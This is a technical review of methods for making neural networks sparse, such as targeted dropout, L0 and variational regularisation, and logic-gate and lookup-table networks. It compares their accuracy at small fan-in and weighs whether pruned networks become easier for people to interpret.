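Gomez and colleagues explain the effect with an idealised network made of two separate subnetworks. Each can produce the right answer by itself, and the network's output is the average of the two. One subnetwork has larger weights, so the ranking protects it and dropout disturbs only its weaker partner. These disturbances sometimes spoil the average. Since the protected subnetwork already has the right answer, training can lower the loss by shrinking the weights that connect the weaker subnetwork to the output. When they reach zero, deleting that subnetwork changes nothing. (The protected subnetwork must also double its contribution, because an average with zero gives only half the right answer.)

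This argument assumes that the parts of a network are completely redundant, but in a real network each part usually contributes something to the output. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is $y = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$. Weights of 1 and 0.5 fit the target perfectly, but deleting the smaller weight leaves a mean squared error of 0.25.

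Now suppose that $w_2$ drops out with chance $\alpha$ during training and $w_1$ never does. For linear regression with dropout, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, give an exact solution, which they credit to Srivastava and colleagues:

$$\theta = \Big(X^\top X + \mathrm{diag}(X^\top X)\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\Big)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}$$

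Each row of $X$ holds the inputs of one example, $\alpha_i$ is the drop rate of weight $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the weight's average value over training, counting it as zero in steps where it is dropped. Without the term in $\lambda$, this is the ordinary least-squares solution. Dropout therefore penalizes the weights that can drop out, and the penalty grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the results depend on how strongly the two inputs are correlated.

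| Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error after deleting $w_2$ | Lowest error possible with $w_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bottom row is the case that Gomez and colleagues describe. When the inputs are identical, $w_1$ takes over all of $w_2$'s contribution to the output. At a correlation of 0.8 it takes over most of it, and deleting $w_2$ does less than half the damage it would do after ordinary training. However, targeted dropout leaves a small error (0.03) before pruning, whereas ordinary training leaves none. When the inputs are unrelated, targeted dropout has no effect on the weights, because $x_1$ carries no information about $x_2$ and 0.5 remains the best value for $w_2$ whenever it is present.

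So the argument holds to the extent that the large weights can reproduce what the small ones contribute. In this model, fine-tuning $w_1$ after ordinary training and pruning would also reach the lowest possible error, so targeted dropout saves the fine-tuning step but doesn't give a better result. In a deep network, the two methods could reach different solutions. Gomez and colleagues' results on larger networks fit the same pattern. Pruning did far more damage on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, than on CIFAR-10, and they attribute this to the harder task using much more of the network's capacity.

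Applying dropout to everything equally has the opposite effect on redundant parts. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. For suitably standardised inputs, they showed that unit dropout adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \lVert u_i\rVert^2\,\lVert v_i\rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ holds the weights that enter hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ the weights that leave it. Call $\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ the strength of the unit. Two interchangeable units of strength 0.5 incur a penalty of $0.5\lambda$, while one unit of strength 1 and one of strength 0 incur $\lambda$. Ordinary dropout therefore favours many units with limited influence over a few important ones. If only the weaker unit can drop out, the penalty applies to that unit alone, and the cheapest arrangement is to give all the work to the stronger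 one. For someone who wants to delete most of a network, targeting is thus more than a refinement of dropout, since it reverses the direction in which the work moves.

### The ten-unit experiment

Gomez and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 to check that targeted dropout reduces the dependence on small weights. Each network had a single hidden layer of ten ReLU units. One had no dropout, and the other had targeted dropout with $\gamma = 75\%$ and $\alpha = 50\%$. They trained both for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, then deleted the smallest 75% of the weights.

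| | No dropout | Targeted dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before pruning | 38.11% | 40.09% |
| Accuracy after pruning | 26.13% | 40.14% |
| Estimated change in loss from pruning | 0.1207 | 0.0146 |

Pruning lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 12 percentage points but did not lower the accuracy of the network trained with targeted dropout. Guessing would score 10%, so the ordinary network lost over 40% of its advantage over chance. The estimated change in loss from pruning was about eight times smaller with targeted dropout. This estimate uses the same Taylor expansion as Optimal Brain Damage, but includes the slopes and pairwise terms that Le Cun and colleagues left out.

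Gomez and colleagues also drew a picture of where each network's dependence lies. They computed the Hessian $H$, the full table of second derivatives of the loss, and formed a matrix with the entries

$$\theta_i\,H_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

where $\theta_i$ is the value of weight $i$. Half the sum of the entries for a set of weights gives the second-order estimate of the damage from deleting that set. In the earlier example of two weights of 0.5 that both read an input of 1, the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, every second derivative is 2, and the matrix is

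$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Half the bottom-right entry is 0.25, the cost of deleting $w_2$. Half the sum of all four is 1, the cost of deleting both. If training moves the weights to 1 and 0 instead, the network computes the same thing, but the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and deleting $w_2$ costs nothing.

In the figure of the ten-unit networks, the largest 25% of the weights come first and the smallest 75% come last, so the bottom-right block of each matrix belongs to the weights that pruning will delete. Large entries appear across much of the matrix without dropout, including in that block, but with targeted dropout nearly all of them are in the top-left corner, which belongs to the weights that pruning keeps.

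The experiment compares only two networks, so it can't show whether the two-point difference before pruning is more than chance. Neither network was trained with ordinary dropout, so it also can't show how much of the benefit comes from the targeting. Gomez and colleagues did test ordinary dropout on a larger image classifier, ResNet-32, where it performed worse than no dropout at high sparsity.

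The surviving network would also be hard to read. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a neuron that keeps a quarter of its weights still has 768 inputs. Targeted dropout has to work at much higher sparsity before a person could follow a neuron's connections.

### Ramping targeted dropout and Xtreme dropout

At very high sparsity, the basic method did worse than Smallify, which attaches a trainable gate to each weight or unit and pushes the gates towards zero. Gomez and colleagues responded with ramping targeted dropout, in which $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ both start at zero and rise during training. In their ResNet experiments, $\gamma$ rises to 95% of its final value over the first 49 epochs and reaches the full value over the next 49. $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0 to 100%, apparently over the same 98 epochs (the paper gives this schedule in "steps").

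With a final $\gamma$ of 0.9, an average step includes 57% of the weights at epoch 49 and 10% at epoch 98. Raising the drop rate gradually avoids the trade-off that a constant rate imposes. Early on, small weights are present in most steps and can grow large enough to be kept. By the end of the ramp, every candidate for pruning is dropped in every step, so the network trains in exactly the form it will have after pruning. The baseline ResNet ran for 256 epochs, and a ramped run of that length would spend the last 158 adapting to its final connections.

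Once $\alpha$ reaches 100%, this method is nearly the same as Zhu and Gupta's gradual pruning. The two differ during the ramp, when Zhu and Gupta's cubic schedule makes most of its cuts early and removes weights outright instead of at random. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* uses a schedule closer in timing, with a warm-up that prunes nothing, a linear rise in sparsity, and a final phase at constant sparsity. It also removes the smallest weights outright. Neither paper includes an experiment that isolates what randomness adds to a gradual schedule.

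Xtreme dropout is a ramping version that fixes a number of weights instead of a share. Gomez and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks, where the counterpart of a neuron is a filter, a small block of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Each layer gets its own $\gamma$, set so that every filter ends with the same small number of nonzero weights. Xtreme-3 leaves three per filter and Xtreme-4 leaves four. For a neuron or filter with $n$ incoming weights, keeping $k$ of them requires

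$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

In the digit network, keeping three weights per neuron would mean setting $\gamma$ to 99.6% for the 784-input layer and 90.6% for a 32-input layer. If the rule also covered the output layer, 222 of the 26,432 weights would remain.

Of the variants that Gomez and colleagues describe, the one that keeps a fixed number of connections per neuron comes closest to a network that a person could draw. They developed it to compress networks further and did not try to interpret the filters. The fixed number also ignores how many connections each neuron needs, so a neuron that needs ten gets three, as does a neuron that needs only one.

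### How other sparsifying methods differ

$L^1$ regularisation adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights, times a constant $\beta$, to the loss. This pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. Suppose a weight would settle at $a$ under the loss $\frac12(w-a)^2$ alone. With the penalty, it settles at zero if $|a| \le \beta$, and otherwise ends up closer to zero by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.05 goes to zero, but a weight of 0.9 also shrinks to 0.8. Targeted dropout applies no such penalty to the weights it protects.

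An $L^0$ penalty avoids the shrinkage by penalizing the number of nonzero weights, regardless of their size. That count has no useful gradient, because it jumps when a weight reaches zero and is flat everywhere else. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, therefore multiply each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1. The gate comes from a smooth distribution that extends slightly beyond both ends, and the method sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A gate can be exactly 0, or closed, but the probability that it is open changes smoothly, so gradient descent can lower the sum of these probabilities. The finished network replaces the random gates with fixed values, which can lose the sparsity reached during training. Gale and colleagues point out that a weight whose gate is closed in 10% of training steps will still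 be nonzero afterwards. When they applied the method to individual weights in an image classifier, the network was sparse during training but had no zero weights at the end.

In variational dropout, Molchanov and colleagues multiply each weight by random noise and learn the amount of noise for each weight during training. The loss includes a term that rewards noise, so the noise stays low only for weights that must be precise. Afterwards they delete every weight whose noise corresponds to a drop rate above about 95%, usually without fine-tuning. If training starts from random weights, the method tends to delete many of them before training can make them useful. Molchanov and colleagues avoid this by starting from a trained network or by phasing in the noise term, which serves much the same purpose as the ramp in targeted dropout. On images with random labels, their method deleted every weight,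 whereas networks with ordinary dropout memorised the labels.

Both methods learn which weights to drop, and both need a second trainable number for every weight. Targeted dropout needs none, because the size of a weight determines whether it is a candidate for dropping. It also reaches a sparsity that the user sets in advance, whereas the other two require the user to search for a penalty strength that produces the desired sparsity. But targeted dropout can't detect that one layer needs more connections than another.

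Later work combines parts of these approaches. *Adaptive Dropout for Pruning Conformers* (2024) learns a separate probability of keeping each unit in a speech-recognition network and removes units whose probability falls to zero. *Adaptive Training of INRs via Pruning and Densification* (2025) studies networks that store a signal, such as an image. It replaces targeted dropout with "targeted weight decay", which shrinks the weights of nearly redundant neurons until deleting those neurons does no harm.

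Gomez and colleagues report that targeted dropout outperforms the $L^1$, $L^0$ and variational methods, but their test favours it. They cut the same share of weights from each matrix, as targeted dropout prepares a network for. This puts methods that choose a different sparsity for each layer at a disadvantage. A network trained with Smallify had reached 98.8% sparsity by itself with good accuracy, but it degraded rapidly once they forced equal cuts on every layer. The large comparison by Gale and colleagues might have resolved the question, but it did not include targeted dropout.

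## What a few weights per neuron cost in accuracy

Pruning can remove more than nine tenths of the weights from a network trained on handwritten digits without lowering its accuracy, but each neuron may still have dozens of inputs. Reducing those to a handful usually lowers accuracy. The size of the drop depends mainly on how much larger the network is than its task requires. The drop is small on MNIST, moderate on CIFAR-10, and severe on ImageNet and in translation.

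### LeNet-300-100 on MNIST

The usual test network for pruning on MNIST is LeNet-300-100. It has the same layout as the digit network described earlier, but its hidden layers have 300 and 100 neurons, which gives it about 266,000 weights. Han and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned it down to about 22,000 weights, and its test error fell from 1.64% to 1.59%. Frankle and Carbin reset the surviving weights to their starting values after each round of pruning. With 13.5% of the weights left, their networks were about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the dense one, and with 3.6% left, accuracy fell back to the dense network's level.

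The table converts these results into average fan-in, using the share of weights that survived in each layer. Han and colleagues report these shares directly. For Frankle and Carbin, the shares follow from their pruning rates. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights in the hidden layers and 10% in the output layer, so 15 rounds left 3.6% of all the weights.

| Layer | Dense | Han and colleagues | Frankle and Carbin |
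|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden (300 neurons) | 784 | 63 | 28 |
| Second hidden (100 neurons) | 300 | 27 | 11 |
| Output (10 neurons) | 100 | 26 | 21 |
| All 410 neurons | 649 | 53 | 23 |

Sparser versions lose accuracy, but slowly at first. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) lists a digit classifier trained with variational dropout that scored 98.08% with 4,000 weights, at 98.5% sparsity. That weight count and sparsity imply a dense network the size of LeNet-300-100, so the average neuron kept about ten weights. The dense network that Han and colleagues started from scored 98.36%.

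Frankle and Carbin also varied the width of the hidden layers. Whatever the starting size, the pruned networks fell back to the accuracy of their dense originals when between about 9,000 and 15,000 weights remained. Larger networks can reach a higher sparsity because they start with more weights. If the same range applied to the digit network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, it could lose only 43–66% of its 26,432 weights without becoming less accurate than the dense original. The pruned digit classifier that researchers tried to read in 2020 kept 539 weights, far below that range.

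Among networks pruned to the same number of weights, those that started wider were more accurate, even though they had more neurons and so fewer weights per neuron. This is a reason to start with a wide network when the goal is a small fan-in.

### Targeted dropout on ResNet-32

Gomez and colleagues ran their main tests on ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional image classifier, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained it with different settings, then deleted the smallest weights in each filter and measured accuracy without further training.

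| Weights removed | No dropout | Targeted dropout, γ = 0.75, α = 0.66 | Targeted dropout, γ = 0.90, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.71% | 92.64% | 92.53% |
| 50% | 92.20% | 92.65% | 92.54% |
| 70% | 81.88% | 92.66% | 92.56% |
| 80% | 32.02% | 91.86% | 92.54% |
| 90% | 14.63% | 67.58% | 92.48% |

With γ at 0.90, the network lost almost no accuracy when 90% of its weights were removed, although it had already lost 1.2 points during training. The protection ends soon after pruning exceeds the share of weights that training targeted. The network with γ at 0.75 lost almost no accuracy at 80% sparsity but lost 25 points at 90%. Ordinary dropout gave no protection, and its network scored 10.05% at 90% sparsity, about the same as guessing.

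The gap between 92.48% and 14.63% doesn't show that targeted dropout beats good magnitude pruning, because Gomez and colleagues pruned the untreated network once and did not fine-tune it. The standard procedure prunes in rounds and trains in between. In another of their experiments, they deleted 90% of the weights at random before training, and ResNet-32 still reached 90.66%. A randomly chosen tenth of the weights is thus enough for good accuracy if the network trains without the rest. The 14.63% mostly reflects the effect of suddenly losing weights that the network had learned to use. The right comparison would be a pruned network that had been fine-tuned, which Gomez and colleagues did not include.

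At higher sparsity too, comparison with random deletion shows how much choosing the connections helps. At 99% sparsity, random deletion gave 80.86% accuracy, compared with 88.80% for ramping targeted dropout, the version that raises γ and α during training. At 50% and 75% sparsity, the two were within a point. The advantage is also less clear when whole units are removed. On VGG-16, another image classifier, with 95% of its units removed, random deletion scored 31.4% and ramping targeted dropout 30.2% on a task with 100 classes, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

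The paper gives inconsistent figures for the accuracy lost at 99% sparsity. Its introduction reports a drop of less than 4% in test accuracy. The section on ramping reports an accuracy of 87.03%, 6.7 points below the ordinary dense network, and the comparison with random deletion reports 88.80%, 4.9 points below. The introduction's claim would be correct if it compared 88.80% with the 92.53% accuracy of an unpruned network trained with targeted dropout, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. A loss of five to seven points is the safer estimate.

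### Three or four weights per filter

Xtreme dropout, which leaves the same small number of weights in every filter, is the most direct test of a tiny fan-in. ResNet-32 reached 87.06% accuracy with four weights per filter (99.47% sparsity) and 84.7% with three (99.6% sparsity). From these sparsity figures, a filter in the dense network had about 750 weights on average (4 ÷ 0.0053 and 3 ÷ 0.004), so 90% sparsity leaves about 75 weights per filter and 99% leaves seven or eight. Accuracy therefore fell by about one point when filters went from 750 weights to 75, and by nearly eight more when they went from 75 to three.

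The four-weight network matched the 87.03% accuracy that Gomez and colleagues report for ramping at 99% sparsity, and it used about half as many weights. This suggests that giving every filter the same weight limit doesn't in itself reduce accuracy much, although the 88.80% from their other experiment makes the comparison uncertain. They report no repeated runs for any of these ResNet-32 results.

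They also applied Xtreme dropout to ResNet-18, which has fewer but wider layers. It reached 82% accuracy with 29,760 nonzero parameters, including those of its normalisation layers. A single dense layer from a CIFAR-10 image to ten outputs would have 30,720 weights. The ten-unit network in the previous section had about 100 more weights than such a layer and scored 40%.

Convolution accounts for much of this difference. Because the network reuses each filter across the whole image, one weight can represent hundreds of connections. A person would have only three or four weights to examine per filter, but a drawing of every value and connection would still be very large. The results therefore don't carry over to fully connected networks such as the digit network, where each weight is a single connection.

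### Harder tasks leave less to remove

The same method gave much less protection on ImageNet. Gomez and colleagues trained a larger network, which they call ResNet-102, with γ and α both at 0.5, then removed whole units.

| Units removed | ImageNet, no dropout | ImageNet, targeted dropout | CIFAR-10, targeted dropout, same settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 92.21% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 91.96% |
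| 30% | 0.4% | 33.0% | 91.30% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 88.41% |

Training with γ at 0.5 should prepare a network to lose half its units. This nearly worked on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet network became useless well before half its units were removed. Removing units is more damaging than removing scattered weights, so these figures overstate the accuracy loss from pruning the same share of weights. The contrast between the two tasks still holds because both columns come from unit pruning.

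Weight pruning gave a similar result on English-to-German translation. Gomez and colleagues tested a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. The unpruned model scored 26.0. With 70% of the weights removed, it scored 8.9 after ordinary training and 24.1 after targeted dropout with γ at 0.75. With 80% removed, the scores were 0.2 and 12.4. A model trained with γ at 0.90 scored only 0.6 with 90% of its weights removed, although ResNet-32 had survived the same cut with nearly the same drop rate.

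Spare capacity explains the pattern. As in the earlier example of two correlated inputs, the large weights can take over only the part of the small weights' contribution that they can reproduce, and that part is smaller on a hard task. No form of dropout can fit the rest into a network that is too small for it. Reaching 99% sparsity therefore depends as much on the size of the original network as on the quality of the pruning method. Gomez and colleagues did not report results for ramping on ImageNet or translation, so a better schedule might recover some of the lost accuracy on those tasks.

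### Networks designed around a small fan-in

Hardware engineers also limit fan-in, because if a neuron has few inputs and each input can take only a few values, a small table can list the neuron's output for every combination. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire, looks up such tables very quickly. *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) gives each neuron a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs before training, trains the weights as usual, and then converts each neuron to a table. A neuron with six inputs of two bits each needs a table of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ rows, and each extra input bit doubles the number of rows.

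The first of two test tasks was to sort particle jets, sprays of particles from collisions at the physics laboratory CERN, into five types using 16 measurements. A network with three inputs per neuron scored 67.8%, and a larger one with four scored 71.8%. The second task was to detect malicious network traffic. With seven inputs per neuron, a network of 693 neurons scored 83.88% and one of 1,105 neurons scored 91.30%, so the extra neurons recovered much of the accuracy lost by limiting each neuron's inputs.

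*PolyLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2023) lists results from less restricted networks for comparison. Pruned networks with no fixed limit on fan-in reached 75–76% on jets, and a dense network with binary weights reached 92% on network traffic. In the paper's own method, each neuron computes a polynomial of its inputs instead of a weighted sum. Three inputs per neuron were then enough for 75% on jets, and six gave 96% on MNIST, the same as a dense binary network but about two points below LeNet-300-100. However, a polynomial of degree 4 in six inputs has 210 coefficients, so a neuron that computes one would be much harder to interpret than a sum of six terms.

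Logic gate networks are an extreme case, with two inputs per neuron. Each input is 0 or 1, so a gate can compute only 16 functions, such as AND and OR. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* trains these networks by letting each gate compute a weighted mixture of smooth versions of all 16, then keeping only the function with the largest weight. The wiring is random and never changes. To classify a digit, the network counts how many gates output 1 in each of ten groups and picks the digit whose group has the highest count. With 384,000 gates, it scored 98.47% on MNIST, compared with 98.40% for a large dense network. On CIFAR-10, even 5.12 million gates reached only 62.14%, while the best fully connected dense network in the comparison, which had access to finer colour information, scored 74.3%.

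A network with a fan-in of two can still be large. The 384,000 gates have 768,000 connections, nearly three times as many as dense LeNet-300-100. A gate's name completely describes what it computes, but a person would have to follow far more gates than LeNet-300-100 has neurons.

### Learning which connections to keep

Most of those gates are unnecessary if training can choose the wiring. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) give each input of each gate a trainable weight for every possible source, and keep the source with the largest weight. A single layer of 8,000 gates then scored 98.45%, about the same as 384,000 gates with random wiring. Two layers of 8,000 scored 98.92%, and two layers of 2,000 lookup tables with six inputs each scored 98.88%. *LILogic Net* (2025) also reports 98.47% for one layer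 of 8,000 gates with learned connections.

Such a layer has 16,000 connections, close to the 9,000–15,000 weights that Frankle and Carbin's pruned networks needed, though the two kinds of network have little else in common. The final step adds more connections because it sums 800 gates for each digit. Training is less sparse than the result, since choosing two of 784 pixels for each of 8,000 gates takes about 12.5 million trainable weights. Like pruning and targeted dropout, the method finds a sparse network by searching through a dense one. *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity*, the method with equal fan-in mentioned earlier, avoids the dense network by moving a fixed number of connections around during training.

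In *BitLogic*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks of lookup tables on MNIST. To isolate the effect of fan-in, they changed only the number of inputs per table and the width of the layers.

| Inputs per neuron | 8,000 neurons per layer | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.69% | 89.58% | 93.75% |
| 4 | 91.13% | 94.85% | 97.12% |
| 6 | 93.83% | 96.44% | 97.61% |

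Cutting the inputs per neuron from six to two lowered accuracy by nine points at the smallest width and four at the largest. Cutting them from six to four lowered it by only half a point at the largest width, so on this task extra neurons can make up for most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by giving each neuron fewer inputs. A layer of 16,000 neurons with two inputs each has as many connections as one of 8,000 with four, but the four-input network was 1.6 points more accurate, and at double the width it was still 1.1 points more accurate. Frankle and Carbin found that spreading a given number of weights over more neurons helped, but their neurons had far more inputs on average. Spreading connections more thinly seems to help down to some number of inputs per neuron and hurt below it, at least for these two kinds of neuron.

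The absolute accuracies in the table are low because Bührer and colleagues used one simple training recipe for every method. Under that recipe, a logic gate network with 64,000 gates per layer scored 93.68%, well below the published results for such networks.

The training recipe probably also explains a disagreement about learned wiring. Bührer and colleagues found that letting each neuron choose its inputs from the whole previous layer lowered accuracy to about 81%, seven points below networks that chose from a short list. They used a learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, Mommen and colleagues' two-layer networks also fell, to 82%, and raising the rate to 0.1 removed the problem.

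### How far a small fan-in can reach

A small fan-in also limits how much of the input can affect a neuron. If every neuron has $k$ inputs, a neuron in layer $L$ can depend on at most $k^L$ of the network's inputs. The digit network has three layers of weights, so each digit's score could depend on at most 27 of the 784 pixels if every neuron had three inputs. With five inputs the limit is 125, and with ten it is 1,000, which is more than the number of pixels. ResNet-32 has so many layers that three weights per filter impose no practical limit, which may be one reason Xtreme-3 works as well as it does.

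*From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares logic gate networks with dense networks as the number of image classes grows. On a mix of MNIST-like datasets with 11 classes, the best logic gate network scored 97.40% and a dense network 96.20%. With 67 classes, both scored about 83%. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, logic gate networks came close to the dense network for up to 100 classes, but no setting matched it beyond that, and doubling the number of gates did not help significantly. The paper proposes the limited number of inputs each gate can depend on as one explanation for the failure on harder images. After six layers of two-input gates, each final gate depends on at most 64 of the 9,216 input bits.

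The total for each class sums the outputs of many such gates, so it can depend on more of the image than a single gate can. But a sum can't detect a pattern that exists only in a combination of distant parts unless some gate receives all of them. Convolution helps here, as it did for ResNet-32. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) reports up to 99.35% accuracy on MNIST.

### One input per neuron

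A fan-in of one becomes practical for data in tables, such as medical or credit records, where each input already has a meaning. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) proposes SparXnet, in which each first-layer neuron learns to select a single input. The neuron's weights are positive and sum to 1, and training gradually pushes one of them towards 1 and the rest towards 0. A separate small network then turns the selected input into a curve, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these curves. The small networks are dense, but a plot of each curve shows everything its network does, so nobody needs to read the weights.

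Ledent and Liu compared models on six data sets by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. SparXnet did better than a dense network on five of the six. On customer churn, it scored 0.832 and the dense network scored 0.754. The exception was heart disease, where SparXnet scored 0.853 and the dense network 0.874. That puts SparXnet fourth among the six models tested on heart disease, despite the paper's claim that it was always in the top three.

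The dense network was a weak baseline on these six tasks, though. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat SparXnet on all of them, and logistic regression, which is simpler than either network, beat it on four. The scores are also averages over the five runs out of 30 that did best on validation data. The credit model that Ledent and Liu interpret, which uses six selected inputs, was clearly less accurate than their best credit models, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with an average of 0.91.

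### Accuracy and fan-in compared

The table below gives average fan-in where the limit isn't fixed. For networks designed with a small fan-in, sparsity is the share of possible connections between neighbouring layers that are missing, calculated from the layer sizes. The fan-in for logic gate and lookup-table networks excludes the final counting step for each class. Where possible, baselines come from the same paper as the sparse network. The dense and sparse networks often differ in size and training, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

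| Network | Task | Fan-in | Sparsity | Accuracy | Dense baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Han and colleagues | MNIST | 53 | 92% | 98.41% | 98.36% |
| LeNet-300-100, Frankle and Carbin | MNIST | 23 | 96.4% | Same as dense | Not given |
| Variational dropout, listed in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* | MNIST | About 10 | 98.5% | 98.08% | 98.36% |
| Polynomial neurons, Andronic and Constantinides | MNIST | 6 | 98.4% | 96% | 96% (binary weights) |
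| Lookup tables, learned wiring, Mommen and colleagues | MNIST | 6 | 99.6% | 98.88% | 98.40% |
| Logic gates, learned wiring, Mommen and colleagues | MNIST | 2 | 99.95% | 98.92% | 98.40% |
| Logic gates, random wiring, *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* | MNIST | 2 | Over 99.9% | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| ResNet-32, targeted dropout, Gomez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | About 75 | 90% | 92.48% | 93.71% |
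| ResNet-32, ramping, Gomez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7–8 | 99% | 87.03% or 88.80% | 93.71% |
| ResNet-32, random deletion, Gomez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7–8 | 99% | 80.86% | 93.71% |
| ResNet-32, Xtreme-4, Gomez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 99.47% | 87.06% | 93.71% |
| ResNet-32, Xtreme-3, Gomez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 99.6% | 84.7% | 93.71% |
| ResNet-18, Xtreme, Gomez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Not given | 99.8% | 82% | Not given |
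| Logic gates, random wiring, *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* | CIFAR-10 | 2 | Over 99.9% | 62.14% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-102, targeted dropout, Gomez and colleagues | ImageNet | About 70% of dense | 30% of units | 33.0% | 75.7% |
| Transformer, targeted dropout, Gomez and colleagues | Translation | Not given | 80% | 12.4 BLEU | 26.0 BLEU |
| Random wiring, Umuroglu and colleagues | Particle jets | 4 | 96% | 71.8% | 75–76% (pruned, no fan-in limit) |
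| Polynomial neurons, Andronic and Constantinides | Particle jets | 3 (2 in first layer) | 95% | 75% | 75–76% (pruned, no fan-in limit) |
| Random wiring, Umuroglu and colleagues | Network traffic | 7 | Not given | 91.30% | 92% (binary weights) |
| SparXnet, Ledent and Liu | Six tabular data sets | 1 in first layer | Not given | AUC 0.70–0.99 | AUC 0.67–0.99 |

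## Reading a pruned network: the argument and the first attempt

Limiting each neuron to a few inputs usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so it is worthwhile only if people can understand the smaller network better. In 2020, a small group of researchers tested this by pruning the 784-32-32-10 digit network until its accuracy fell and then drawing what was left. They could follow only parts of the drawing, and the clearer version was the one with more weights.

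### The case for few inputs

In the digit network, a path is a chain of three weights from a pixel through one neuron in each hidden layer to an output. Each digit's score depends on 32 × 32 × 784 = 802,816 paths. If every neuron had three inputs, each score would depend on 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths.

Paths matter because they add up to the score. A ReLU neuron either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero, so for any given image

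$$z = \sum_{\text{open paths}} x_i\,w_{ij}\,w_{jk}\,w_k + \text{terms from the biases}$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of the pixel at the start of the path and the three $w$'s are the weights along it. A path is open if both of its hidden neurons have positive totals. With 27 paths, a person can write out the whole sum and see which terms decided the answer.

Different images activate different paths through the network, but pruning also makes this variation manageable. A score in the dense network depends on 64 hidden neurons, which can be on or off in $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. With three inputs per neuron, a score depends on at most 12 hidden neurons, which have at most 4,096 combinations.

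A person can also check everything that a three-input neuron does. Suppose the inputs stand for a curve at the top of the image, a curve at the bottom and ink in the centre, and each is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The weights are 1, 1 and −2, and the bias is −1. Of the eight combinations of inputs, only both curves with an empty centre gives a positive total, so the neuron is a crude detector of the digit zero. A neuron with 784 such inputs would have $2^{784}$ combinations to check.

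Giving each neuron only a few inputs should also limit superposition. If a network spreads a concept over ten neurons that it also uses for other concepts, a later neuron has to take input from most of the ten to tell the concepts apart. A neuron with three inputs can't do this, so training should favor keeping each concept on a few neurons. OpenAI hopes for a similar effect in its sparse language models.

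*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives another reason to want fewer connections. The paper studies "virtual weights", which describe the direct effect of one of a model's readable components on another. A language model passes information between its layers through a channel with limited capacity, so a large virtual weight can join two components that never occur together in real text. Someone reading the weights would see a connection that does nothing useful. If researchers could identify these "interference weights" accurately, removing them might leave a sparse model that shows the real circuits.

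This isn't quite an argument for magnitude pruning, since an interference weight can be large. In an earlier toy model, Turner and colleagues found that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit. That measure is closer to the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage than to ranking weights by size.

### The case against

If a neuron takes input only from neurons 4, 17 and 29, that list describes its inputs completely but is useless to someone who doesn't know what those three neurons detect. The problem begins in the first layer, where the inputs are single pixels. A person may learn less from three scattered pixels than from all 784 weights, because the full set forms a picture in which strokes can be visible.

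A shortage of weights might also lead a network to use each one for several purposes. Suppose a network has to detect two unrelated patterns. It could use two neurons with four weights each, or one neuron with six weights that detects both. A tight limit on the number of weights favours the shared neuron, which is harder to name. There is little direct evidence that pruning causes this sharing, and *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found that pruning a large image classifier did not make its units less interpretable until accuracy declined.

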